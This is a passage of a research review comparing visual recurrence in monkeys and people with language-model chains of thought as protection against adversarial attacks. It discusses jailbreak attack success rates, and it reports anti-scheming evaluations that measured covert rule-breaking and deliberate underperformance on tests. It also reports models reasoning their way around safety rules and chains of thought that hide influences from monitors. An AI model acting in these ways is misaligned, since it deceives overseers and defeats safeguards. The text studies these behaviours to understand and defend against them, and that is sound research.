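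They then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys while each image appeared for 100 milliseconds. For every 10-millisecond window, they trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the neural activity. An image's solution time was the moment when this classifier became as accurate as the monkeys. The median solution time was 145 milliseconds for challenge images and 115 milliseconds for control images.

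IT cortex began responding to both groups at practically the same time, so a slow start does not explain the delay. Each classifier used a single time window, so it could not have gained by adding up spikes over a longer period. The delay was about the same when the monkeys watched the pictures without having to choose. Signals take roughly 10 to 15 milliseconds to pass from one stage of the pathway to the next, so 30 milliseconds is long enough for at least two more stages of processing.

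AlexNet's internal activity also matched early IT responses better than late ones, predicting about 44% of the explainable variation between 90 and 110 milliseconds but less than 20% by the time IT cortex had solved many of the challenge images. At short exposures, a mask shown immediately after the image hurt performance more on challenge images than on control images. This difference disappeared at 267 milliseconds.

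The images in these experiments were hard, but no attacker had optimised them. The experimenters chose the challenge images because AlexNet failed on them and primates did not, whereas an attacker would look for images that primates get wrong. The results show that the extra 30 milliseconds turn an unclear IT pattern into a clear one when the image contains enough evidence. It is unknown how the same process would treat a pattern that already clearly represents the wrong object, and small perturbations can greatly change the responses of individual IT sites.

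Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, tested where some of the late signals come from. They used a drug to silence parts of monkeys' ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe outside the main visual pathway, while recording from IT cortex. IT activity more than 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared became less informative about the object, and the monkeys made more mistakes on the pictures whose objects IT cortex identifies late. Both the activity and the behaviour came to resemble those of feedforward models. This is stronger evidence for recurrence than the delay alone, because the experimenters intervened on the feedback instead of only observing it.

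Wehrheim and Kar (2026) studied the feedback in *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout* by recording from 437 neurons in IT cortex and 234 in the prefrontal region. Prefrontal activity did not match the monkeys' choices better than IT activity did, as it should have if the prefrontal region merely read the answer out of IT cortex. It accounted for about 10% of the IT responses on average, and for markedly more on late-solved pictures. When Wehrheim and Kar subtracted the part of IT activity that they could predict from the prefrontal region, the object became harder to read from what remained. They also found that the prefrontal region confines IT activity to a smaller range of patterns relevant to the task. A pull towards plausible objects would have that effect, although these analyses rest on correlations between the two regions.

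### Recurrence or simply more depth

The late responses might reflect something special about feedback, or just a longer computation. A recurrent network with four areas that runs for five steps can be unrolled in time into a feedforward stack of 20 areas, which repeats the same connection weights every four areas. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite a test in which ResNets, a family of very deep feedforward networks, did about as well on standard vision tasks when engineers forced their layers to share weights in this way.

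The equivalence is weaker in the other direction, because a deep feedforward network can be rewritten as a small recurrent one only if repeating the same operation is useful. The recurrent version can also stop early on easy images and run longer on hard ones.

The MIT recordings fit this equivalence. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late IT responses better than shallower ones such as AlexNet, and so did CORnet, a recurrent network with only four areas. The deeper networks also failed on fewer pictures, and IT cortex took even longer to solve the ones they still failed on.

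In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) looked for tasks on which recurrence would give an advantage. They altered pictures of objects from eight categories in 16 ways that earlier work had linked to recurrent processing, such as hiding 80% of the object or placing it against clutter. They used the answers of 218 people, who saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, sometimes followed by a mask. The mask reduced accuracy on the harder alterations but had no significant effect on the easier ones, which suggests that the hard pictures engaged recurrence in people.

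Maniquet and colleagues then gave the same task to fifteen artificial networks, some feedforward and others with lateral connections, feedback connections or both. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters (r = 0.69), and recurrence made no significant difference once they had controlled for size. VGG16, a large feedforward network, was by far the most accurate. The researchers also compared the networks' wrong answers with people's. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones made mistakes that were less like people's (r = −0.84), but the feedforward networks showed no such trend.

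The experiment tested only 15 networks, so it could have missed a modest benefit from recurrence. The measure of network size also matters, because added connections increase the number of parameters but not the number of neurons, and Maniquet and colleagues acknowledge that recurrence would look better if they measured size in neurons. They took each network's answer at one time step, so the results do not show whether any single network improved as it ran. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that adding feedback connections is enough to produce human-like robustness.

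Other comparisons favour recurrence in some conditions. Ernst and colleagues built a four-layer feedforward network with the same number of parameters as their two-layer network with lateral connections. When the covered digits could appear anywhere in the picture, the recurrent network made errors on 25% of them and the feedforward network on 34%. When the digits were always in the centre, the feedforward network did slightly better, with errors on 16% against 18%. But the recurrent network applied eight layers of processing to each picture over its four time steps, while the feedforward network applied only four. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) compared networks of equal computational depth and found that a recurrent network run for 24 steps did better on corrupted photographs than a feedforward network.

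None of these pictures were adversarial, and there is less direct evidence on attacks. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) includes a test of RAFT, a network that estimates motion in video and can repeat its refinement step any number of times. More repetitions made it more robust to white-box attacks. This gives some support to the view that extra time itself improves robustness, but RAFT estimates motion rather than naming objects, and the gain may partly reflect the difficulty of optimising an attack through many repeated steps.

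If recurrence amounts to depth, viewing an image for longer and extending a chain of thought both add steps that depend on earlier ones. But the equivalence between recurrence and depth concerns which functions a system can compute, and does not imply that either system uses its extra steps to reject an attack.

### Trying, checking and reversing

With a chain of thought, a model can use extra steps to state a hypothesis, test it against the question, and reverse it in one sentence, which a settling network cannot do. If the settling network's update is a contraction, an old error shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. An error in a chain of thought stays in the text word for word, but the model can write a correction after it and answer from the correction.

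Experimenters study this by planting errors in a model's reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes inserting a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and checking whether the rest of the chain recovers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts models' responses to planted errors into three kinds. In its biology example, the planted step states that the Golgi apparatus, rather than the mitochondria, produces a cell's energy. The model may continue reasoning correctly about mitochondria as if the step were not there, correct the step by stating that the Golgi apparatus packages proteins, or accept the step and choose the wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B accepted a planted error in a logic puzzle where A was to the left of B and B was to the left of C. The planted step concluded that A must be to the right of C, and the model gave the order as C, A, B.

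Models also fail to undo many of their own errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, reasoning models recovered and reached the right answer after 40.8% of detected failures, compared with 17.8% for models trained to follow instructions without long reasoning. On the logic test LogiQA2, however, the instruction-trained models recovered more often. When neither kind of model made a detectable mistake, both were right at least 96% of the time, so most of the difference between them on these tests came from recovery.

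*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined how errors develop in a small reasoning model's answers to competition mathematics problems. The errors often appeared early, and later steps made sense locally but carried them forward. Sometimes the model still reached the right answer when it continued again from the same point. Since the text up to that point was identical, whether it recovered depended partly on random sampling.

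The timing of an error also matters slightly. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that, in one series, models scored 0.89 on average when the experimenters inserted wrong reasoning a tenth of the way through the chain, and 0.92 when they inserted it seven tenths of the way through. Both scores are high, so a single bad passage seldom ruined the answer. But a model may reject an inserted error more easily than one of its own, because the misunderstanding that caused its own error is still there when it checks its work.

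Some additional steps may not improve the answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reviews earlier findings that cutting a chain short often leaves the answer unchanged, especially in larger models. It also cites a study of models similar to o1, in which the first complete solution was correct in over 92% of cases, while later solutions took up about 40% of the tokens. A longer chain therefore does not always add computation that could improve robustness, just as a recurrent network gains nothing from further steps once it has reached a steady state.

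### When earlier input shapes a later percept

A recurrent state keeps no word-for-word record, but it can still carry an early error forward. Perceptual hysteresis is the clearest example. When someone watches a picture change gradually from one object into another, the same intermediate picture can look like either object, depending on which one came first.

The network with two resting states behaves this way. If it starts at "spider" and b falls slowly, the state stays on the spider side until b reaches about −0.53, well after the evidence has begun to favour "snake". If b then rises, the state stays on the snake side until b reaches about +0.53. Between those values, the answer depends on which side the state was already on, because the pull that removes small perturbations also keeps the network at an outdated answer.

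Ernst and colleagues found hysteresis in recurrent networks trained only on still images. They tested the networks on 45 sequences of 40 frames, in which one handwritten digit gradually turned into another, and then played each sequence backwards. The networks switched answers at different frames in the two directions. A simple filter that lags behind its input could not reproduce this pattern, so slow response alone does not explain it. In about half of the sequences, the networks output only the two relevant digits, and in the rest they also gave unrelated answers along the way.

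What people have just seen can bias their next percept either towards it or away from it. Liaci, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Positive and negative hysteresis effects*, showed people ordered series of nine ambiguous cubes and nine versions of the Mona Lisa with different curves to the mouth. People tended to keep seeing the cubes as they had just seen them, but with the faces they tended towards the opposite expression. *Untangling perceptual memory*, a brain-imaging study, traces the attracting and repelling effects to separate cortical networks. Brascamp, Knapen and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Timescale Perceptual History Resolves Visual Ambiguity*, found that when an ambiguous picture disappears and returns, what people see depends on a much longer history than the latest percept alone.

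This history could help or hurt a person looking at a single perturbed photograph. Someone who has just seen a clean image of a spider may be harder to fool, but a misleading first glimpse could bias what they see next. An attacker who controls a sequence of pictures has more opportunities to exploit this history. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested attacks on artificial agents that control simulated bodies and keep a recurrent summary of what their cameras have shown. Perturbing only every other frame still did substantial damage, which suggests that one clean frame was not enough for the summary to recover. Attacks early in a run also affected decisions made after the attacks had stopped. Part of that effect may be physical, because an agent that has stumbled is in a worse position even if its summary has recovered.

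## What training makes the additional steps do

A recurrent network can settle on the wrong object, and a chain of thought can lead to the wrong answer. Whether the extra steps tend to correct mistakes depends on how the model was trained.

### How each system acquires its steps

Evolution set the general wiring of the visual cortex, and development and years of looking at natural scenes tuned it. Those scenes are full of shadows, clutter and half-hidden objects, so animals benefit from feedback that helps resolve them. Some of the selection pressure was adversarial, because prey that were hard for predators to see were more likely to survive. But no animal's ancestors met perturbations optimised against a neural network, so any protection recurrence gives against them is a by-product.

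Neuroscientists have not settled which learning rule the cortex uses. Engineers train an artificial recurrent network by unrolling it and calculating how much each connection contributed at each step to the final error. This requires an exact record of past activity, which the brain is not known to keep.

The rule for a reasoning model is known, because its developers choose it. If R(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to prompt x, the simplest form of reinforcement learning moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

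E[ R(x, y) · ∇θ log P(c, y | x) ],

where c is the chain of thought. The reward depends only on the answer, but it changes the probability of the whole chain. Every sentence in a chain that ended well becomes more likely, including false or irrelevant ones, and only averaging over many chains favours the steps that helped.

Zaremba and colleagues did not train the o1 models against the attacks they tested, so the resistance they found on arithmetic tasks was also a by-product. Content policies are different because developers train models to follow them.

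### Teaching a model to recall written rules

OpenAI trained its o-series models, including o1, with a method called deliberative alignment. In earlier safety training, developers used written rules only to label responses as good or bad, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the model the text of the rules instead:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
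2. Take a prompt from a known safety category, put the rules for that category in the model's instructions, and collect the chain of thought and answer that it writes.
3. Score the results with a second model that can read the rules, and discard the poor ones.
4. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining chains and answers.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the second model to supply the reward.

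The model first samples a chain of thought c and an answer y from P(c, y | s, x), where s is the text of the rules and x is the input. Fine-tuning then raises P(c, y | x), so the model learns to write what it would have written if given the rules. This method doesn't require people to write example chains by hand.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take payments for a pornographic website in a way the police cannot trace. The user disguises the request by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses.

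OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, the collection of forbidden requests and jailbreaks (ways around a model's rules) that Zaremba and colleagues also used. The score for each request averages only the worst tenth of the responses across all the jailbreaks. o1 avoided harmful answers better than the other models and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from them in much more than its safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training.

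An attacker's prompts will usually differ from the training data, so it matters which cases a test holds out from training. OpenAI reported strong generalisation to unfamiliar safety scenarios, and a later study tested this with a different kind of rule, a general one against scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about this rule before they act. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training data, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Apollo Research cautions that models increasingly recognise such environments as tests, which complicates the result. The evaluations also measured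 the model's own misconduct rather than its resistance to attackers.

### Reproductions in open models

Smaller open models have gained less from the method. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 examples made this way, without the final stage of reinforcement learning. They compared this with training on refusals alone, and with reasoning from a short principle and some worked cases. The training prompts contained no jailbreaks. They tested the models on StrongREJECT requests disguised with PAIR, in which an attacking language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and PAP, which adds a misleading pretext.

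| Share of attacks that succeeded | No added training | Bare refusals | Detailed rules | Short principle and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | 44% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | 19% | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 84% | 51% | 80% | 79% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 49% | 6% | 40% | 31% |

Bare refusals protected the models better than reasoning over detailed rules in every row, but the models that gave bare refusals also refused many more harmless requests. In this experiment, reasoning mainly helped by making the models somewhat safer while keeping them useful.

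Jin and colleagues also tested a prompt that included the detailed rules and told the model to reason about them, without any added training. The PAIR attack's success rate against Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, fell from 84% to 56%. Against LLaMA-3-8B, which had no training in long reasoning, it rose from 44% to 78%. Rules seem to help a model that has already learned to use a chain of thought, but can make other models more vulnerable. Fine-tuning gave Deepthought little of the robustness it had gained from the prompt, perhaps because 500 examples were too few.

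Training also seems able to add a safer way of responding without removing the old one. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used reasoning models to teach six smaller models and then drew eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The unsafe responses had internal activations closer to those of the untrained student model than the safe responses did. Choosing the response least like the untrained model's reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark.

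If unsafe behaviour persists from the base model, developers may need to intervene earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (October 2026) proposes continuing the base model's training on documents that use one reasoning format for both safety questions and general tasks. The format includes a description of the possible consequences of answering.

### Being right about an object and being right under a rule

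An answer to a request is safe or unsafe only relative to some standard, whereas a photograph of a spider shows a spider whatever the rules are. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) expresses safety as a function V(S, x, y), which equals 1 if answer y to prompt x complies with the specifications S, and 0 if it does not. The function always returns 1 or 0, but real rules may not settle a case, because they can conflict, omit a situation, or depend on a word that readers interpret differently.

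Objects have borderline cases too, like the football whose sides an attacker made visibly straighter. But an attacker limited to small perturbations usually cannot turn an unmistakable spider into a borderline one, whereas changing a few words in a request can make it unclear whether a rule applies.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such edges in OpenAI's published specification. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Three language models read the whole specification and judged whether five OpenAI models' answers complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two judges,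 was 0.42.

When the five models' answers differed most, the judges flagged all five by majority vote in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% when the answers differed least. If the rules allow any acceptable answer, five very different answers should include at least one, so Zhang and colleagues read these cases as signs of contradictions or ambiguity in the specification. They designed the requests to be difficult, so everyday requests would presumably cause less disagreement.

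Developers can sometimes make a rule easier to apply by changing what it is about. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit requests depended on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example in which o3 supplied full technical details for igniting pyrotechnics remotely, then refused when a more suspicious wording asked for the same details. For GPT-5, OpenAI adopted a rule about the response itself, which asks whether it would make harm materially easier. The training still began with chains that refer to the rules, but the reinforcement learning used the reward

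r = h · s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and an uninformative refusal earns little. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response.

This takes away one of the attacker's advantages, because the model can always inspect what it is about to write, even when a user hides their intent. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, GPT-5 gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways, but changing only the safety training in a smaller model also made its answers to dual-use requests safer. However, *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports that models still change their behaviour after minor paraphrases of dual-use requests.

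### Why ambiguity might defeat longer reasoning

A variant of the majority-vote calculation shows why the clarity of a rule should matter. Let m be how strongly the rules, read correctly, favour refusing a request. Suppose a model's judgement after n steps is m plus a random error with standard deviation σ/√n, and the model complies if the total is below zero. The probability that it complies is

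Φ(−m√n / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| What the rules favour | Compliance after 1 step | Compliance after 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing (m = σ/2) | 31% | 2% |
| Neither (m = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Answering (m = −σ/2) | 69% | 98% |

As with the majority vote, the numbers are only illustrative, but they distinguish the two explanations Zaremba and colleagues give for why longer reasoning did not stop some attacks on content policies. If the rules are ambiguous, m is near zero. If the grader and the policy don't match, the rules permit the rewritten request, so m is negative and longer reasoning makes the model more likely to answer.

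In one example from Zaremba and colleagues that fits this mismatch, the original request asks how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, and the rewritten version asks how people did so in previous years. The model described in general terms how people copied and paraphrased without citation. The grader counted this as a violation, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. However, in the test that expert judges graded, human attackers still produced violations at the highest level of reasoning, so a faulty grader cannot explain every failure.

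Another possible explanation is that attackers seeking harmful information could rewrite the entire request, while those in the arithmetic tasks could not. Zaremba and colleagues also let the attacker write anything in a test based on rules from OpenAI's specification that they considered unambiguous. They report that longer reasoning helped on their unambiguous tasks, including this one, which suggests that freedom to rewrite is not enough to cancel the benefit.

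A model may also recognise that a rule applies and reason its way around it. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that, after harmless training on mathematics or code, reasoning models justified harmful requests by assuming that the user had innocent motives. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track an internal signal of refusal through the reasoning chains of several open models. The signal dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning in poorly aligned models, but dropped little or even rose in better aligned ones. More precise rules would not fix a model that had recognised a harmful request and complied anyway.

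The evidence favours some combination of ambiguity and grader mismatch as the explanation for the o1 results, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. To measure this, experts could take the attacks that succeeded at the highest level of reasoning and judge the model's responses against the policy alone. Responses that all the experts consider permitted would indicate grader mismatch, and responses they disagree on would indicate an ambiguous rule. Clear violations would mean the model failed to apply a rule it should have known.

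### Whether the chain reflects what determines the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. Anthropic tested faithfulness with hints in 2025, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. One kind of hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

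In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Young found higher rates across 12 models, from 39.7% to 89.9%, with an average of 69.7% over 10,276 switched answers and a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's result to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second method of classifying the same chains raised the average to 82.6%, so the exact rate depends on the method used. Both studies found models following hints that their chains did not mention.

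Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79% of the influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 88% of the chains of thought and 29% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

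*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful chains also occur on ordinary questions without hints, though less often in reasoning models than in other models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that a model may, for example, answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. It also describes chains that say nothing false but leave out important parts of the decision.

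A chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer and still determine that answer, so experimenters test the effect of the text separately. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Gemma-2-9B followed an error planted in its written reasoning to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The kind of error explained little of the difference. With numerical errors alone, the rate was 64.5% on difficult arithmetic. The model could solve easy problems without its written steps but needed them for hard ones, so errors in those steps led to wrong answers more often on hard problems.

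Whether a model refuses seems to depend heavily on its chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open models on 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, sampling five chains for each prompt and five answers for each chain. Each answer was scored from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. Answers that shared a chain varied much less than answers that shared only a prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment, the average standard deviation among answers with the same chain was 0.003.

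That figure alone is weak evidence, because a chain that ends by announcing a refusal will lead to one even if the refusal was determined before the chain began. A test on a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 is more convincing, because the experimenters supplied the first sentence of the chain. The model's average compliance score was 0.98 when that sentence raised the question of how someone might commit identity theft, and 0.00 when it noted that someone was asking how to do so. The decision in this model could depend on incidental wording, while in GPT-OSS-20B it usually formed more gradually.

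### What unfaithful chains would mean for robustness

Experimenters judged attacks by their effect on the final answer, so the measured gains from longer reasoning do not depend on whether the chains are faithful. Faithfulness matters for predicting whether the gains will extend to new attacks. If a model refuses a request because it has worked through a rule, a new disguise should fail as long as the rule still clearly applies. But the model might instead refuse because the request resembles its training examples, and write reasoning about policy that doesn't affect the decision. A disguise that removes the resemblance could then succeed, and a longer chain might add more text about the policy without preventing this.

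Deliberative alignment trains a model on chains of thought that refer to the rules, so it could teach the model to cite a rule without depending on it. One test would be to edit the rule partway through a chain so that it permits what it forbade, and see whether the answer changes. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results suggest that the answer would often change, but they did not edit rules.

Unfaithful chains would also weaken monitoring. A hint that changes an answer without appearing in the chain works much like a successful prompt injection that leaves no trace for a defender to find. Longer reasoning could make such injections rarer without making the remaining ones easier to detect.

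Visual recurrence has no equivalent problem, because late activity in IT cortex is part of the computation, not a description of it. Kar and DiCarlo's silencing experiment addresses the comparable question for vision, whether this activity affects the choice at all, and suggests that it does.

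## Whether extra time holds up against an attacker who adapts

An attack may fail more often at longer processing times because the system has become harder to fool, or because the attacker designed the attack for a shorter time and has not tried again. Let S(u, t) be the success rate at processing time t of the best attack that an attacker can find against the system at processing time u. Most experiments increase t but keep the same attack, so u stays fixed. A defender needs to know whether S(t, t) falls as t increases, because a determined attacker will search again at whatever processing time the system uses.

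When forty people attacked o1-preview, the success rate roughly halved from the lowest level of reasoning to the highest, both for new attempts and for prompts found at other levels. Longer reasoning therefore helped even when attackers searched for prompts against the level being tested. But stronger attacks are possible than forty people typing prompts. For human vision, nobody seems to have searched for perturbations that fool viewers at a particular viewing time.

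### What an attacker can do to a model but not to a brain

An attacker with a model's weights can run the model on the same input thousands of times, starting from an identical state each time. The attacker can't reset a person this way, because a viewer who has seen the spider once will remember it, and what they saw recently can bias what they see next. The same viewer may also answer differently on two identical trials, so an attacker learns little from a single answer.

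The largest difference is that an attacker with a model's weights can compute the gradient, which shows how every pixel value affects the probability of "snake", with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Getting the same information by asking people would be impractical. An average over n two-way answers has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so detecting a shift of 2 percentage points at two standard errors takes 2,500 answers. A picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 colour values. Testing them one at a time would take about 490 million answers, or 31 years at two seconds each, and even that would be too few, because a single value would shift people's choices by far less than 2 points. Attackers who see only a system's answers have methods that need fewer answers, but they still need many consistent ones.

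Users of commercial reasoning models usually see text and not probabilities, and the company can close an account that sends thousands of attacks. Even an attacker who has the weights cannot take a gradient through the random choice of a word, although the soft-token attack on the o1 models avoided this problem by using chains of thought prepared in advance. Longer chains also cost more to attack: at a fixed price per token, one try against a 10,000-token chain costs as much as 100 tries against a 100-token chain. An attacker with a fixed budget therefore searches less thoroughly when the model reasons for longer, and this can be mistaken for robustness.

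Lack of access cannot fully explain why people resist these attacks. A perturbation usually fools even a network that the attackers did not use to build it, though they have no more access to that network than to a brain. That network, however, shares much of its design and training with the ones they did use. In these tests, people may be safer mainly because the attackers' substitute is a poor copy of human vision, and a better copy could make people easier to fool.

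### Small perturbations and unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether perturbations still influence people who can look for as long as they like. Their first experiment reanalyzed Elsayed and colleagues' data. In each of the three new experiments that followed, viewers saw two versions of one photograph side by side until they chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as a cat.

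The experimenters used six networks to generate the perturbations, with ℓ∞ limits of 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They optimised the perturbations to survive rotation, rescaling and shifting, because people at home view their screens from different angles and distances. In the table, "bias" is the percentage of the time people chose the version that the networks scored as more cat-like, minus 50%.

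| Experiment | The two versions, when the question is about cats | Participants | Bias (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat, made more cat-like or less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Another object, pushed towards "cat" or given the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Another object, pushed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

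The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but even a limit of 2 had a reliable effect. The bias in Experiment 2 might have arisen because the perturbation sharpened or blurred the cat. In Experiment 3, people might have picked the version that looked more distorted, though a control experiment suggested that they did not. Experiment 4 avoids both problems by using the same pair for a question about cats and a question about trucks. People tended to choose a different version for each question, which a general difference in quality cannot explain.

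These viewers still recognized the object. If the photograph shows an omelette, they know that neither version is a cat. When people had to name single pictures, they made few errors, even at the largest limit of 16.

A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose the photograph's evidence for "omelette" exceeds its evidence for "cat" by M, and a perturbation reduces this lead by d. A viewer naming one picture makes a mistake only if random noise in their judgement outweighs the remaining lead, M − d. A viewer comparing two versions sees the same omelette in both, so M cancels out. If the judgement of each version has noise with standard deviation σ, the viewer chooses the more cat-like one with probability

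Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. In Experiment 4, people chose the version that the networks predicted 52% of the time at a limit of 2, which corresponds to a d of about 0.07σ. If M is 3σ, a shift of that size raises the error rate in naming from about 0.13% to 0.17%, which no ordinary experiment would detect.

Perturbations therefore still influence people who have unlimited viewing time, although the object's own features still determine what people call it. People made extra naming errors in the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, but that test allowed perturbations of up to 32, which may be large enough to hide useful parts of the picture.

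The effect on networks was much larger. A network not used to build the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time in the comparison where people made it 52% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the difference arises mainly because people learn from richer experience, use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have recurrent connections. Only recurrent connections directly involve extra processing time.

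### Whether people can anticipate a network's mistakes

If people and networks respond to the same misleading features, an attacker can use a network as a stand-in for a person. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) argued that their responses overlap a good deal. Five of its eight experiments used "fooling images", patterns that show no real object but are confidently labelled as one by a network. For example, a network labelled an orange-yellow blob as a bagel. When 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When people chose from 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

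Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) showed in their reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, that the last figure depends on how one counts agreement. Someone guessing at random would match one label in 48 on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted as agreeing with the network anyone who matched two or more, plus half of those who matched exactly one. By that method, blindfolded people would show 45% agreement. On average, people matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this experiment matched the network on half of the pictures.

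People's agreement with the network also depended on which alternative labels they were offered. The network had labelled one picture containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives because these can all include a similar shape. Across ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, close to the chance level of 25%. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People seem to have used colours and shapes to rule out unlikely labels, without seeing the object in the network's label.

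Zhou and Firestone are right that people agreed with the networks more often than chance in their experiments, but the reply by Dujmović and colleagues shows that this agreement is weak and depends heavily on the pictures and the options. When Dujmović and colleagues made their own pictures resembling television static, agreement fell to chance. Agreement was no higher for pictures that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. People chose the networks' label for these pictures less often than chance when the alternatives shared its superficial features.

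Neither study varied viewing time or tried to fool people, so neither tests whether extra time protects them. But the dispute affects how to interpret experiments that do test this. If a perturbation that works on almost every network can mean nothing to a person, then people's resistance to perturbations made using networks is weak evidence that they would resist one designed to fool them.

### Perturbations from networks closer to human vision

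In another experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which apply small local filters across a picture, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can directly relate distant parts of it. People were asked which of two pictures looked more like the target class, and they chose the one from the self-attention networks 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Those perturbations contained stronger edges, which people tend to rely on.

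Adversarially trained networks are much better substitutes. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* used them to perturb pictures that people then sorted into nine categories. It reports that at an ℓ2 limit of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture's category. Perturbations from ordinary networks had very little effect. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the pictures are 224 pixels square, as is usual for such networks, this limit allows an average change of about 20 steps per value on the 0-to-255 scale, less than the 32 steps in the spider experiment.

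These were transfer attacks, because the networks guided the search and people only judged the results. An attacker with no access to anyone's brain could therefore change most people's answers by choosing a better network. This is strong evidence that earlier attacks were much weaker than the strongest possible attacks on people. An attacker who can measure the target's responses may do even better. For example, repeated refitting to a monkey's IT sites strengthened the attacks over several days.

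It is less clear that the people were mistaken. *L-WISE* (2024) helps people learn difficult categories by using similar perturbations to make each picture a stronger example of its true class. Sometimes this emphasises features that were already there, but in one picture it added what looked like a whole extra antelope in the foreground. If a perturbation towards "snake" adds a recognisable snake over the spider, a person who answers "snake" is describing the picture accurately.

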